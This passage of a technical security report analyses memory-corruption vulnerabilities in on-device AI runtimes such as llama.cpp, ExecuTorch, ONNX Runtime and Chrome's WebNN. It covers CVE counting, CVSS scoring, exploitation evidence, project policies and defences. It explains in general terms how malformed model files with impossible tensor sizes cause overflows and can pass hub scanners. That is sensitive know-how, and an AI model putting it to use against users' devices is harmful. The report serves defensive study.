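Developers also differ in which flaws they think deserve a CVE. More than half of the CVEs from IvySyn's tests were for aborts, whereas ONNX Runtime's developers gave no CVE numbers to the native-code fixes in version 1.25.0. A search of NVD like the one by Sen and colleagues would miss those flaws, however serious they were. A flaw can also be counted twice, as four of the llama.cpp flaws from January 2024 were, or go months without a CVE number, as Cyera's did.

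Bounties affect where researchers look. Google paid $43,000 for one WebNN flaw, probably far more than most open-source phone engines could offer, so a researcher who needs the income has good reason to examine Chrome first.

A project may have no recorded flaws only because nobody has looked for them. LocalAI had no model-artifact flaws in the dataset, but LIMAScan found two with 15 tests in less than four minutes. One was in a separate GGUF parser, written in Go, that lacked a type of limit llama.cpp's developers had already added to their own parser.

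### Did AI raise the 2026 counts?

AI contributed to several of the 2026 findings, but it is hard to say how many real flaws it added. A language model wrote the first version of the ExecuTorch fuzzing program, which the consultants could have written themselves. Jeremy Brown's AI-assisted search led to a second CVE number for what appears to be Bleeding Llama, and Hermes Agent's six claims about GGUF parsers remain unconfirmed. Easier searching can lead to more weak reports as well as more real discoveries.

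The number of security fixes in Chrome also rose, from 29 in the March release to 370 in Chrome 151. Automated searching, perhaps using AI, would explain such a rise, but so would a change in which fixes Google lists. Only one of the 370 fixes was in WebML.

It is still unclear whether AI raised the overall count for runtimes. To find out, researchers would need to compare how flaws were found in 2026 and in earlier years, but most CVE entries do not include this information.

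### Why academic reviews miss these flaws

Two academic reviews of AI security on phones and other small devices appeared in 2026, and neither includes memory corruption in runtimes among the attacks it surveys. The first, by Huang and colleagues, excludes general flaws in mobile apps unless they "directly interact with on-device inference". A loader flaw could meet that condition. Their description of a phone's AI system includes a runtime layer, which loads models and manages buffers, but the attacks they list against that layer aim to steal models or private data.

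The second is *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review for which Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues selected 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences from Scopus, a database of academic publications. The attack papers cover adversarial inputs (six), theft of models (four), physical attacks (two), data privacy (two), tampering (two) and draining the battery (one).

The apparent exception in the review's list of attacks, "Integer Overflow Exploits", refers to overflow in the model's calculations during inference, not in a loader's calculation of how much memory to reserve. The review lists it under theft of intellectual property, and it comes from research on protecting models with 8-bit weights.

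The search method explains much of the gap. Tsiatsikas and colleagues combined phrases such as "on-device inference" with terms such as "attack", "model stealing" and "backdoor". They did not search for "fuzzing", "buffer overflow" or "memory corruption". They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which ruled out the security advisories and company research that describe most of the known runtime flaws.

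The reviews therefore provide no evidence that runtimes are safe. Sen and colleagues write that they know of no earlier systematic study of flaws in how local language-model software loads models.

### Three similar flaws, three scores

Severity scores have their own problems, because small differences in assumptions can outweigh differences between the flaws. In the three examples below, a malformed model or web page can cause an invalid memory access:

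- OSV gives 9.8 to CVE-2025-54950, the out-of-bounds access in ExecuTorch's model loading.
- Intruder gives 7.8 to CVE-2026-33298, the overflow in llama.cpp's calculation of a tensor's size.
- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-14087* (2026) gives 8.8 to a heap buffer overflow in Chrome's WebNN code that Chromium rated low.

All three scores use version 3.1 of CVSS, which adds a number for impact to one for ease of exploitation and rounds the total up to one decimal place. All three assume the worst impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which contributes 5.873. They also assume that the attack is simple and needs no login. That leaves two assumptions to determine the rest:

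ease of exploitation = 5.38 × route × user action

The route is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.55 for a local one. The value for user action is 0.85 if the victim does not have to do anything and 0.62 otherwise. The three scores work out as follows:

ExecuTorch (network, no user action): 5.873 + 5.38 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 9.760, rounded up to 9.8  
llama.cpp (local, user action): 5.873 + 5.38 × 0.55 × 0.62 = 7.708, rounded up to 7.8  
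Chrome (network, user action): 5.873 + 5.38 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 8.708, rounded up to 8.8

The ExecuTorch flaw would also score 7.8 under the assumptions used to score the llama.cpp flaw. The two-point gap comes entirely from the scorers' different assumptions about how a malicious model would reach the runtime.

CVSS counts tricking someone into opening a malicious file as a local attack, so the llama.cpp score fits a person who downloads a model and opens it. The ExecuTorch score fits an app that automatically fetches a model from a source the attacker controls. CVSS guidance allows the ExecuTorch score because people scoring a library are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case among the programs that use it. But llama.cpp is also a library, so its developers could have made the same assumption.

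How an attacker reaches a flaw and whether a user has to act can affect its severity score almost as much as the damage it can do. A flaw that can only crash a program scores 7.5 if an attacker can trigger it over a network without user action, close to the 7.8 for the llama.cpp overflow, which might allow code execution. In the dataset of 60 flaws, all seven of Ollama's parsing crashes are rated high, while llama.cpp's memory errors range from moderate to critical. The number of critical and high ratings is therefore a poor guide to which product has the more dangerous memory errors.

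### Chromium's ratings and CVSS

Enginsight's *CVE-2026-14087* attributes the low-rated Chrome flaw's 8.8 score to NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD. According to the official description, an attacker must already have taken over the page's process. Chromium lowers its rating for that reason, but NIST still scores the attack as simple and requiring no prior access.

Other WebNN flaws show the same mismatch. The scores in the table come from Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-3913* (2026), OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-8531* (2026), Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11147* (2026), Averlon's *CVE-2026-11063*, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14069* (2026), and OpenCVE's record of the low-rated overflow.

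| CVE | Type of flaw | Must already control the page's process | Chromium's rating | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3913 | heap buffer overflow | no | critical | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-8531 | heap buffer overflow | no | high | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-11147 | use-after-free | no | medium | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-11063 | input not properly validated | yes | medium | 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-14087 | heap buffer overflow | yes | low | 8.8 |
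| CVE-2026-14069 | integer overflow that exposes memory | no | low | 6.5 |

Chromium gave four different severity ratings to four flaws with the same CVSS score. The highest CVSS score, 9.6, went to a flaw that Chromium rated medium and that might let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. CVSS scores are higher when damage spreads beyond the faulty component, which probably explains this one.

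Chromium's ratings are more useful for comparing WebNN flaws with one another, because Google's staff know which process runs the faulty code and what protects it. These ratings cannot be compared directly with those for ExecuTorch or llama.cpp, which run inside many different apps.

### Evidence of real attacks

A severity score does not show whether attackers have exploited a flaw. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that are known to have been exploited. According to OpenCVE, the catalogue does not include two of the WebNN flaws, CVE-2026-8531 (published on 14 May 2026) and CVE-2026-14087 (published on 30 June).

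When CISA assesses a flaw, it can record exploitation as "none", "proof of concept" or "active". Exploit Intel lists CISA's entry as "none" for the critical WebNN overflow, which became public on 11 March 2026. The entries for the llama.cpp overflows of 2025 and March 2026 are "proof of concept", so they don't record active attacks either.

These records contain no confirmed attack on users, but they cover only a few of the flaws and may be out of date, so they do not rule out attacks on runtimes.

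Some databases also give an EPSS score, which estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Exploit Intel lists 0.0008 for the critical WebNN overflow, or about one chance in 1,250. OpenCVE gives scores below 1% for both of the WebNN flaws it lists. The scores rely heavily on attacks that security companies have observed, so they are a poor guide to attacks that those companies would rarely see.

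An attack through a model file could easily go unnoticed. The user would probably see a failed attack as an app crash and blame a damaged download, while the app might keep running normally after a successful one. CISA's catalogue also includes only flaws with CVE numbers, so it would leave out an exploited flaw that has none.

Attackers already use model hubs. Sen and colleagues cite a report by the security company ReversingLabs about malware in Hugging Face models. The malware used pickle files, which can run code without a memory error. An attacker who can get a victim to load a pickle file has little reason to attempt a heap overflow, which may fail on a different device or software version. This may be one reason for the lack of confirmed attacks through memory errors, though it would matter less if pickle files became rare.

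If attackers have used any of these flaws, they more likely targeted exposed Ollama servers than phones. Bleeding Llama required no password and no action by the victim, and because it only read memory, the attacker did not have to get past address randomization.

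## Defences and who is expected to provide them

Software projects disagree about whether a runtime is at fault when a malformed model corrupts its memory. Some treat a model as a program and expect users to trust its source or isolate it, as they would with a stranger's app. Others treat a model as data and expect the runtime to handle a malformed one safely, as a photo viewer must with a malformed photo.

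### Program or data

TensorFlow makes isolation the user's responsibility. According to its security policy, "using untrusted models or graphs is equivalent to running untrusted code". Memory-corruption bugs in an operator count as security issues "only if they are reachable and exploitable through production-grade ...", and TensorFlow asks researchers to demonstrate this on one of Alphabet's published models. The policy covers every repository in the TensorFlow organization. Google first developed LiteRT there, but LiteRT now has a repository elsewhere, so it is unclear how far the policy still applies to it.

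TensorFlow's developers treat some other files as data. They consider PNG images and WAV recordings from strangers safe to open, for example. ExecuTorch's audio loader, which read far past the end of a 48-byte WAV file, would not have met that standard.

The best argument for treating models as programs is that a model can do harm without exploiting a bug. *My model is malware to you* (2025) describes TensorAbuse, an attack that builds malicious behaviour from TensorFlow's own functions. Fixing every memory error would not stop this attack, so it makes sense to tell users to isolate untrusted models.

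This argument is weaker for the formats common on phones. A GGUF file contains no operators, and LiteRT's standard operators mostly do arithmetic on tensors. An attacker will usually need a bug to get from such a file to the rest of the app, so fixing memory errors helps.

The best argument for treating models as data is that the runtime is in a much better position to act than the user. When it reserves memory, it has access to the file's length and every declared size. A person choosing a model in a phone app sees only a name and a download button, and cannot put the model in a virtual machine. A check added to the runtime also protects every app that adopts the new version.

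The ONNX project largely accepts this responsibility for its own library. In a draft security assurance case, ONNX (2026) promises to treat memory errors as in scope when the library parses an untrusted model, infers its tensor shapes, validates it or converts it to another version. By that standard, the out-of-bounds read in its shape calculations (CVE-2026-14647) was a vulnerability. ONNX excludes crashes caused by exhausted resources and the running of untrusted models in its reference implementation.

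llama.cpp's position is harder to pin down. In the version supplied with build b8064, from early 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* advises users to "always execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment such as a sandbox". It accepts vulnerability reports about the core library, ggml, the Python GGUF reader and most of the server. But it also excludes every topic in its advice on safe use, and untrusted models are one of those topics. Read literally, this could exclude any parser flaw that requires a malicious file.

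On 11 January, the developers merged ngxson's *security* (2026), which narrowed what the project considers a vulnerability. Two months later, they still published advisories on two overflows that a malformed GGUF file could trigger. The policy's exclusion probably concerns harm that a model does while running normally, though the policy would be clearer if it said so.

The policy may also help explain the disputed handling of Cyera's reports. In it, the maintainers leave sample programs such as the Android one off the list of covered code and tell users not to expose llama-server to an untrusted network. They may therefore have considered the server flaw out of scope, but they have not published their reasons. The volunteers who run the project ask for 90 days to prepare a fix, require a working demonstration and refuse reports written entirely by AI.

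For ExecuTorch and ONNX Runtime, the developers' actions show who is expected to provide defences better than general policy does. The developers of PyTorch, ExecuTorch's parent project, tell users that "Pytorch models are programs". Yet ExecuTorch's loading flaws received CVE numbers in 2025, and its developers fixed most of the audit's findings. ONNX's document does not cover ONNX Runtime, which is a separate project, but ONNX Runtime's release notes list fixes for many operator flaws as security fixes. Its developers also stopped malicious models from referring to weight files outside the model's own folder, according to Safety's *PyPI* (2026).

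Fixing such flaws does not guarantee that every model is safe to open. Cygan and colleagues advise developers not to load untrusted models with ExecuTorch until its validation has improved significantly. They kept that advice in the final report, even though it also describes the fixes.

### Checks when the model loads

Central validation means checking every size, offset and index in one place, as soon as the loader reads it. Cygan and colleagues also recommend preventing the code that creates an object, such as a tensor, from creating an invalid one, and documenting whether each function checks its own input.

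This approach can stop wrapped sizes, conflicting fields, bad indices and excessive memory requests. The llama.cpp overflow of March 2026 is good evidence for the approach, because it bypassed a fix that had protected only one of several related calculations.

The checks themselves cost little. For a model with 1,000 four-dimensional tensors, the size calculations need three multiplications each for the dimensions and one for the element size:

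1,000 × (3 + 1) = 4,000 checked multiplications

The harder part of adding checks is the programming, because every function that finds a problem needs a way to report it. ExecuTorch's existing functions stopped the program when a value had the wrong type, so its developers had to add functions that return an error instead.

Central validation cannot check a shape that the model computes while running, and it does not prevent one thread from freeing memory that another is using. It also depends on calculating tensor sizes correctly. Cygan and colleagues suggest rejecting any tensor that has elements but a size of zero bytes. This would catch the ExecuTorch tensor whose calculated size wrapped to exactly zero, but not the llama.cpp tensor whose size wrapped to about 4 MB.

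Overflow-safe arithmetic closes that gap by reporting an error instead of storing a wrapped result. Each calculation needs only an extra test or a reordered comparison, like the safe bounds check described earlier. Finding every calculation that needs one is harder, so Cygan and colleagues recommend running static analysis on each code change and resolving compiler warnings about number conversions. Their review of the fixes supports this use of safe arithmetic, although safe arithmetic does not help when two correctly calculated sizes disagree.

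FlatBuffers verification checks the file's structure. Cygan and colleagues want it to be compulsory for the main file and for every block that a backend parses. ExecuTorch's developers have done most of this, but the full verifier runs on the main file only if the app requests the stricter level of checking. An app that opens files from strangers should request that level.

The verifier makes the program larger and adds some work at startup, which matters most on very small devices. In one test, a 64-byte file crashed ExecuTorch, which is strong evidence that at least the first offset needs a check on every device. GGUF and ONNX files don't use FlatBuffers, so their loaders need structural checks of their own.

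### Rules for whole graphs

A file can have valid offsets and sizes but still describe an impossible network. The rules that Li and colleagues collected from existing tools address this, and some compare one layer with another:

- A layer's input must have the same shape as the previous layer's output.
- The amount of stored weight data must match the layer's settings.
- The outputs of a layer that splits a tensor must add up to its input.
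- Data must not flow in a loop.

Suppose a layer splits 12 channels into two outputs, and the file declares eight channels for each. Each number is plausible on its own, but together they require 16 channels, so a kernel that trusted the declared shapes could read past the end of the input. The rule against loops would have rejected the circular graph that crashed ncnn.

These rules take more upkeep than checks on individual numbers, because someone has to write them for each new operator. Some would also reject valid but unusual networks. A ban on loops, for example, would reject valid programs in ExecuTorch's .pte format, which allows backward jumps. A limit on the number of instructions executed works better there.

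Li and colleagues concluded that no general tool could check phone chip makers' private extensions and that security specialists would have to examine each one. They demonstrated that missing rules caused crashes, but did not measure how many malicious models a complete set of rules would stop.

Loading a model file in ONNX does not check the model's semantics. Developers who want that check must call the checker themselves, and it does not protect apps that never run it.

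### Fuzzing every route into the runtime

Fuzzing can find missing checks before release, though it does not protect users directly. Continuous fuzzing repeats the tests as developers change the code. Cygan and colleagues recommend continuous fuzzing that covers each backend's parser and kernels and uses AddressSanitizer and similar tools.

The audit's results support this advice, since a fairly simple test program produced more than half of the findings. Besides lacking those backends and disk loaders, the program skipped every file with more than one method, which is ExecuTorch's term for a separately callable part of a program. A maintainer therefore needs several test programs that load models in different ways.

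The audit's fuzzer missed the integer overflows, so a maintainer should add values near the limits of 32-bit and 64-bit integers to the fuzzer's dictionary. The maintainer can then use generated models to test kernels that random changes to a file seldom reach.

Fuzzing mainly requires computing time and the work of sorting through crashes, many of them duplicates. Tests on real phones require more resources, but the MNN results suggest that PC tests miss faults in phone kernels. ExecuTorch's developers have extended fuzzing to more parts of the runtime since the audit. Chromium recommends fuzzing any browser interface through which outsiders can reach a model.

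### Why a hub scanner can pass an impossible size

Many model scanners look for embedded code. In a pickle file, a scanner can list the functions that Python would call during loading and flag the file if any of them runs system commands. Fickling, a scanner that Cygan and colleagues recommend for ExecuTorch's debugging files, analyses a pickle's instructions without executing them.

A malformed GGUF file may contain nothing of the kind. Suppose a 10 MB file declares a tensor of two-byte numbers with a million rows and a million columns:

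1,000,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 TB

Each dimension is a valid number in the right field, and the file contains no code for a scanner to find. The weights may come from a model that gives harmless answers, so testing for harmful ones would reveal nothing.

Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT LITERT 300* describes an alert for LiteRT models with unknown or custom operators, which run code outside LiteRT's standard set. This information is useful, but the alert would miss a model made entirely of standard operators with an impossible shape, and it would flag many legitimate models that use custom operators.

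Hubs could easily detect the 2 TB tensor by calculating its size with overflow-safe arithmetic and comparing it with the file's length. This would protect many users, including people with outdated apps. But the scan cannot replace checks in the loader, because the scanner's parser may interpret an unusual file differently from the runtime's parser, and the scan does not cover files from a website, a message or shared storage.

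Publishers can help users choose a source by setting out a model's privacy, safety and security guarantees in a written policy, as Google Open Source Blog's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises. This helps when the publisher is honest, but an attacker can make the same guarantees.

### Signed models

A signature lets a device check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher signs the model with a private key, and the app checks the signature with the matching public key before parsing the file. Thistle, which sells security software for devices, documents this procedure for .tflite files, with a loader that passes a file to LiteRT only if the signature is valid.

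A signature can block every type of malformed file described so far, but only if someone other than the publisher made the file. It does not help if the publisher signs a malicious model or if a harmless model triggers a bug, as any model that output eight-byte integers could in ExecuTorch's XNNPACK backend. llama.cpp's advice to compare a downloaded file's hash (its digital fingerprint) with a known-good value has the same limit, because a file can match the expected hash and still be unsafe.

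Publishers have to protect their keys and replace them if they leak. Signature checks can also slow loading, because the app normally has to read the whole file to calculate its hash. For a 4 GB model on storage that reads 2 GB per second:

4 ÷ 2 = 2 seconds

Checking a model's signature requires reading the whole file, whereas a runtime that maps its weights would at first read only the parts it needs. The app must also prevent changes to the file after the check. In Thistle's example, LiteRT opens the model by its path after the signature check, so the model should be in a folder that other programs cannot write to.

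Chromium considers a model of verified origin as safe as Chrome's other code. But where the model runs still depends on what it does and what data it processes, because even a trusted model may receive a malicious image.

### A separate, restricted process

Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a memory error, though it does not prevent the error. An isolated runtime has its own process and no access to the user's files, saved passwords or network connections. Isolation is also the only defence here that helps against every type of flaw in the report, including use-after-free errors and flaws that nobody has found yet.

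Under Chromium's "rule of 2", code should have no more than two of three risky properties: handling untrusted input, being written in a memory-unsafe language, and running with high privileges. A C++ runtime that opens models from any source already has the first two, so it should run in a sandbox.

On Android, a developer can place the runtime in an isolated service, which lacks the app's permissions and cannot open its private files. The main app opens the model file and passes the service a handle to it, so the service can map the weights without copying them. Ordinary iOS apps have fewer ways to start such a process. On a desktop computer, a container or virtual machine can isolate the runtime, but few people who install a chat app will set one up.

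An attacker who takes over the isolated process can still read the prompts that pass through it and alter the answers. Bleeding Llama shows why one process should not handle several people's conversations.

Sandboxing can also slow a model down, because a tightly restricted process may be unable to use the graphics chip or neural processor. Giving the process access to their drivers exposes more code to attack. Chrome's GPU process has a looser sandbox because it needs this access. Browser developers have long experience with isolation, but the published tests of ExecuTorch and llama.cpp do not measure how well a phone's sandbox would contain these flaws.

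### Memory tagging on recent phones

Some recent phones can detect invalid memory accesses in hardware. Google's Pixel phones have supported Arm's Memory Tagging Extension since the Pixel 8, and Apple introduced a related system, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17. Each 16-byte piece of memory has a four-bit tag, and each pointer has a tag in its unused upper bits. If the two tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor can stop the program.

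Four bits allow 16 different tags, so a stray pointer to randomly tagged memory has about a one in 16 chance of matching. For a simple overrun, an allocator can do better by always giving neighbouring buffers different tags. It can also change a buffer's tag when the program frees it, which catches many use-after-free errors. The tags take up little memory:

4 bits ÷ 128 bits = 3.1%

Memory tagging could turn many heap overflows into crashes. Like AddressSanitizer, though, it would normally miss an overrun from one tensor into the next when both are in the same large block of memory, unless the runtime tagged each tensor separately. Graphics chips and neural processors may also access memory without these checks.

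Developers may need to turn on memory tagging for their apps, and older phones lack the hardware for it. The published ExecuTorch and llama.cpp tests used AddressSanitizer or ordinary builds rather than tagged memory, so the case for using tagging with deep-learning runtimes is based only on how it works.

### Rust, Go and the unsafe parts that remain

Cygan and colleagues suggest writing the next generation of ExecuTorch in a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Go. Programs in these languages normally stop at an out-of-bounds access instead of corrupting memory. Rust also has a compiler option that makes the program stop when an integer overflows. In Go, integers wrap silently, but the later bounds check usually stops the program before any damage occurs. Cygan and colleagues argue that stopping at this point makes exploitation "effectively impossible".

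The evidence from Ollama partly supports them. Sen and colleagues found that the same GGUF fields that cause heap overflows in C and C++ cause crashes in Go. They conclude that the language changes the symptoms but doesn't remove the underlying flaw, which is a missing check. That is true, but the change in symptoms is a large benefit, because a crash harms a user much less than the theft of private data.

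Crashes still need fixing. A Go program can recover from a failed bounds check if its developers have planned for it, but it cannot recover this way from running out of memory. A loader in any language therefore needs size limits.

A runtime written mostly in a memory-safe language can still have memory-safety vulnerabilities. Most of Ollama is written in Go, but in the Bleeding Llama vulnerability, its unsafe conversion code let an attacker read private memory. A Rust runtime would have similar weak points wherever it used Rust's "unsafe" feature or called a C++ kernel, a chip maker's library or a driver, and fast kernels often depend on such code.

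Replacing a whole runtime would take a lot of work and could introduce new bugs. Rewriting only the loader is a more realistic first step. The loader handles the most untrusted data and does relatively little arithmetic, so extra checks would hardly affect speed. The new loader would have to pass each tensor's verified length along with its address, and the remaining C++ code would have to stay within that length.

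### Which measures suit whom

The right measures depend on who chooses the model and who can change the code.

| Who | Measures to put first | What they cannot fix alone |
|---|---|---|
| App developer with a bundled model | a trustworthy source, a signed package, runtime updates, checks on images and audio | runtime bugs that a harmless model can trigger |
| Developer of an app that accepts any model | full verification, memory limits, a restricted process, memory tagging where available | flaws in drivers and system libraries |
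| Runtime maintainer | central validation, overflow-safe arithmetic, compulsory verification, fuzzing of every backend | apps that keep an old version |
| Browser vendor | its own shape checks, a fixed set of operators, a restricted process, fuzzing of the web interface | flaws in libraries that belong to the operating system |

A developer who bundles a model can reduce the risk further by exporting the file from the original weights instead of downloading a ready-made one, so that the developer's own tools write the sizes and offsets. The export should run in an isolated environment, because converters can have flaws too, as Xiaomi's MACE did. Leaving out unused backends also removes code that an attacker might reach.

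An app that accepts any model needs the most protection, because its developer cannot inspect the model files in advance. After keeping the runtime up to date, the best single measure is probably to run it in a restricted process. This still helps when a fix is late, as it was for the five llama.cpp flaws that Tokarev and Itach found unpatched in June 2026.

Runtime maintainers can help the most people with a single change, but a volunteer project may be unable to do everything at once. Checks on sizes and offsets should come before a rewrite in another language, because they take less work and address the errors that researchers have found most often. App developers also need a clear policy on whether the maintainers will treat a malformed model as a security problem or expect the app to contain it.

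Browser vendors have to treat the model graph on any web page as hostile data, because they cannot ask visitors to vet each one. Chromium's guidelines call for a trusted process to control which operations an untrusted model can reach. A vendor can also keep a new feature off by default while it fixes serious flaws, as Google did with WebNN.
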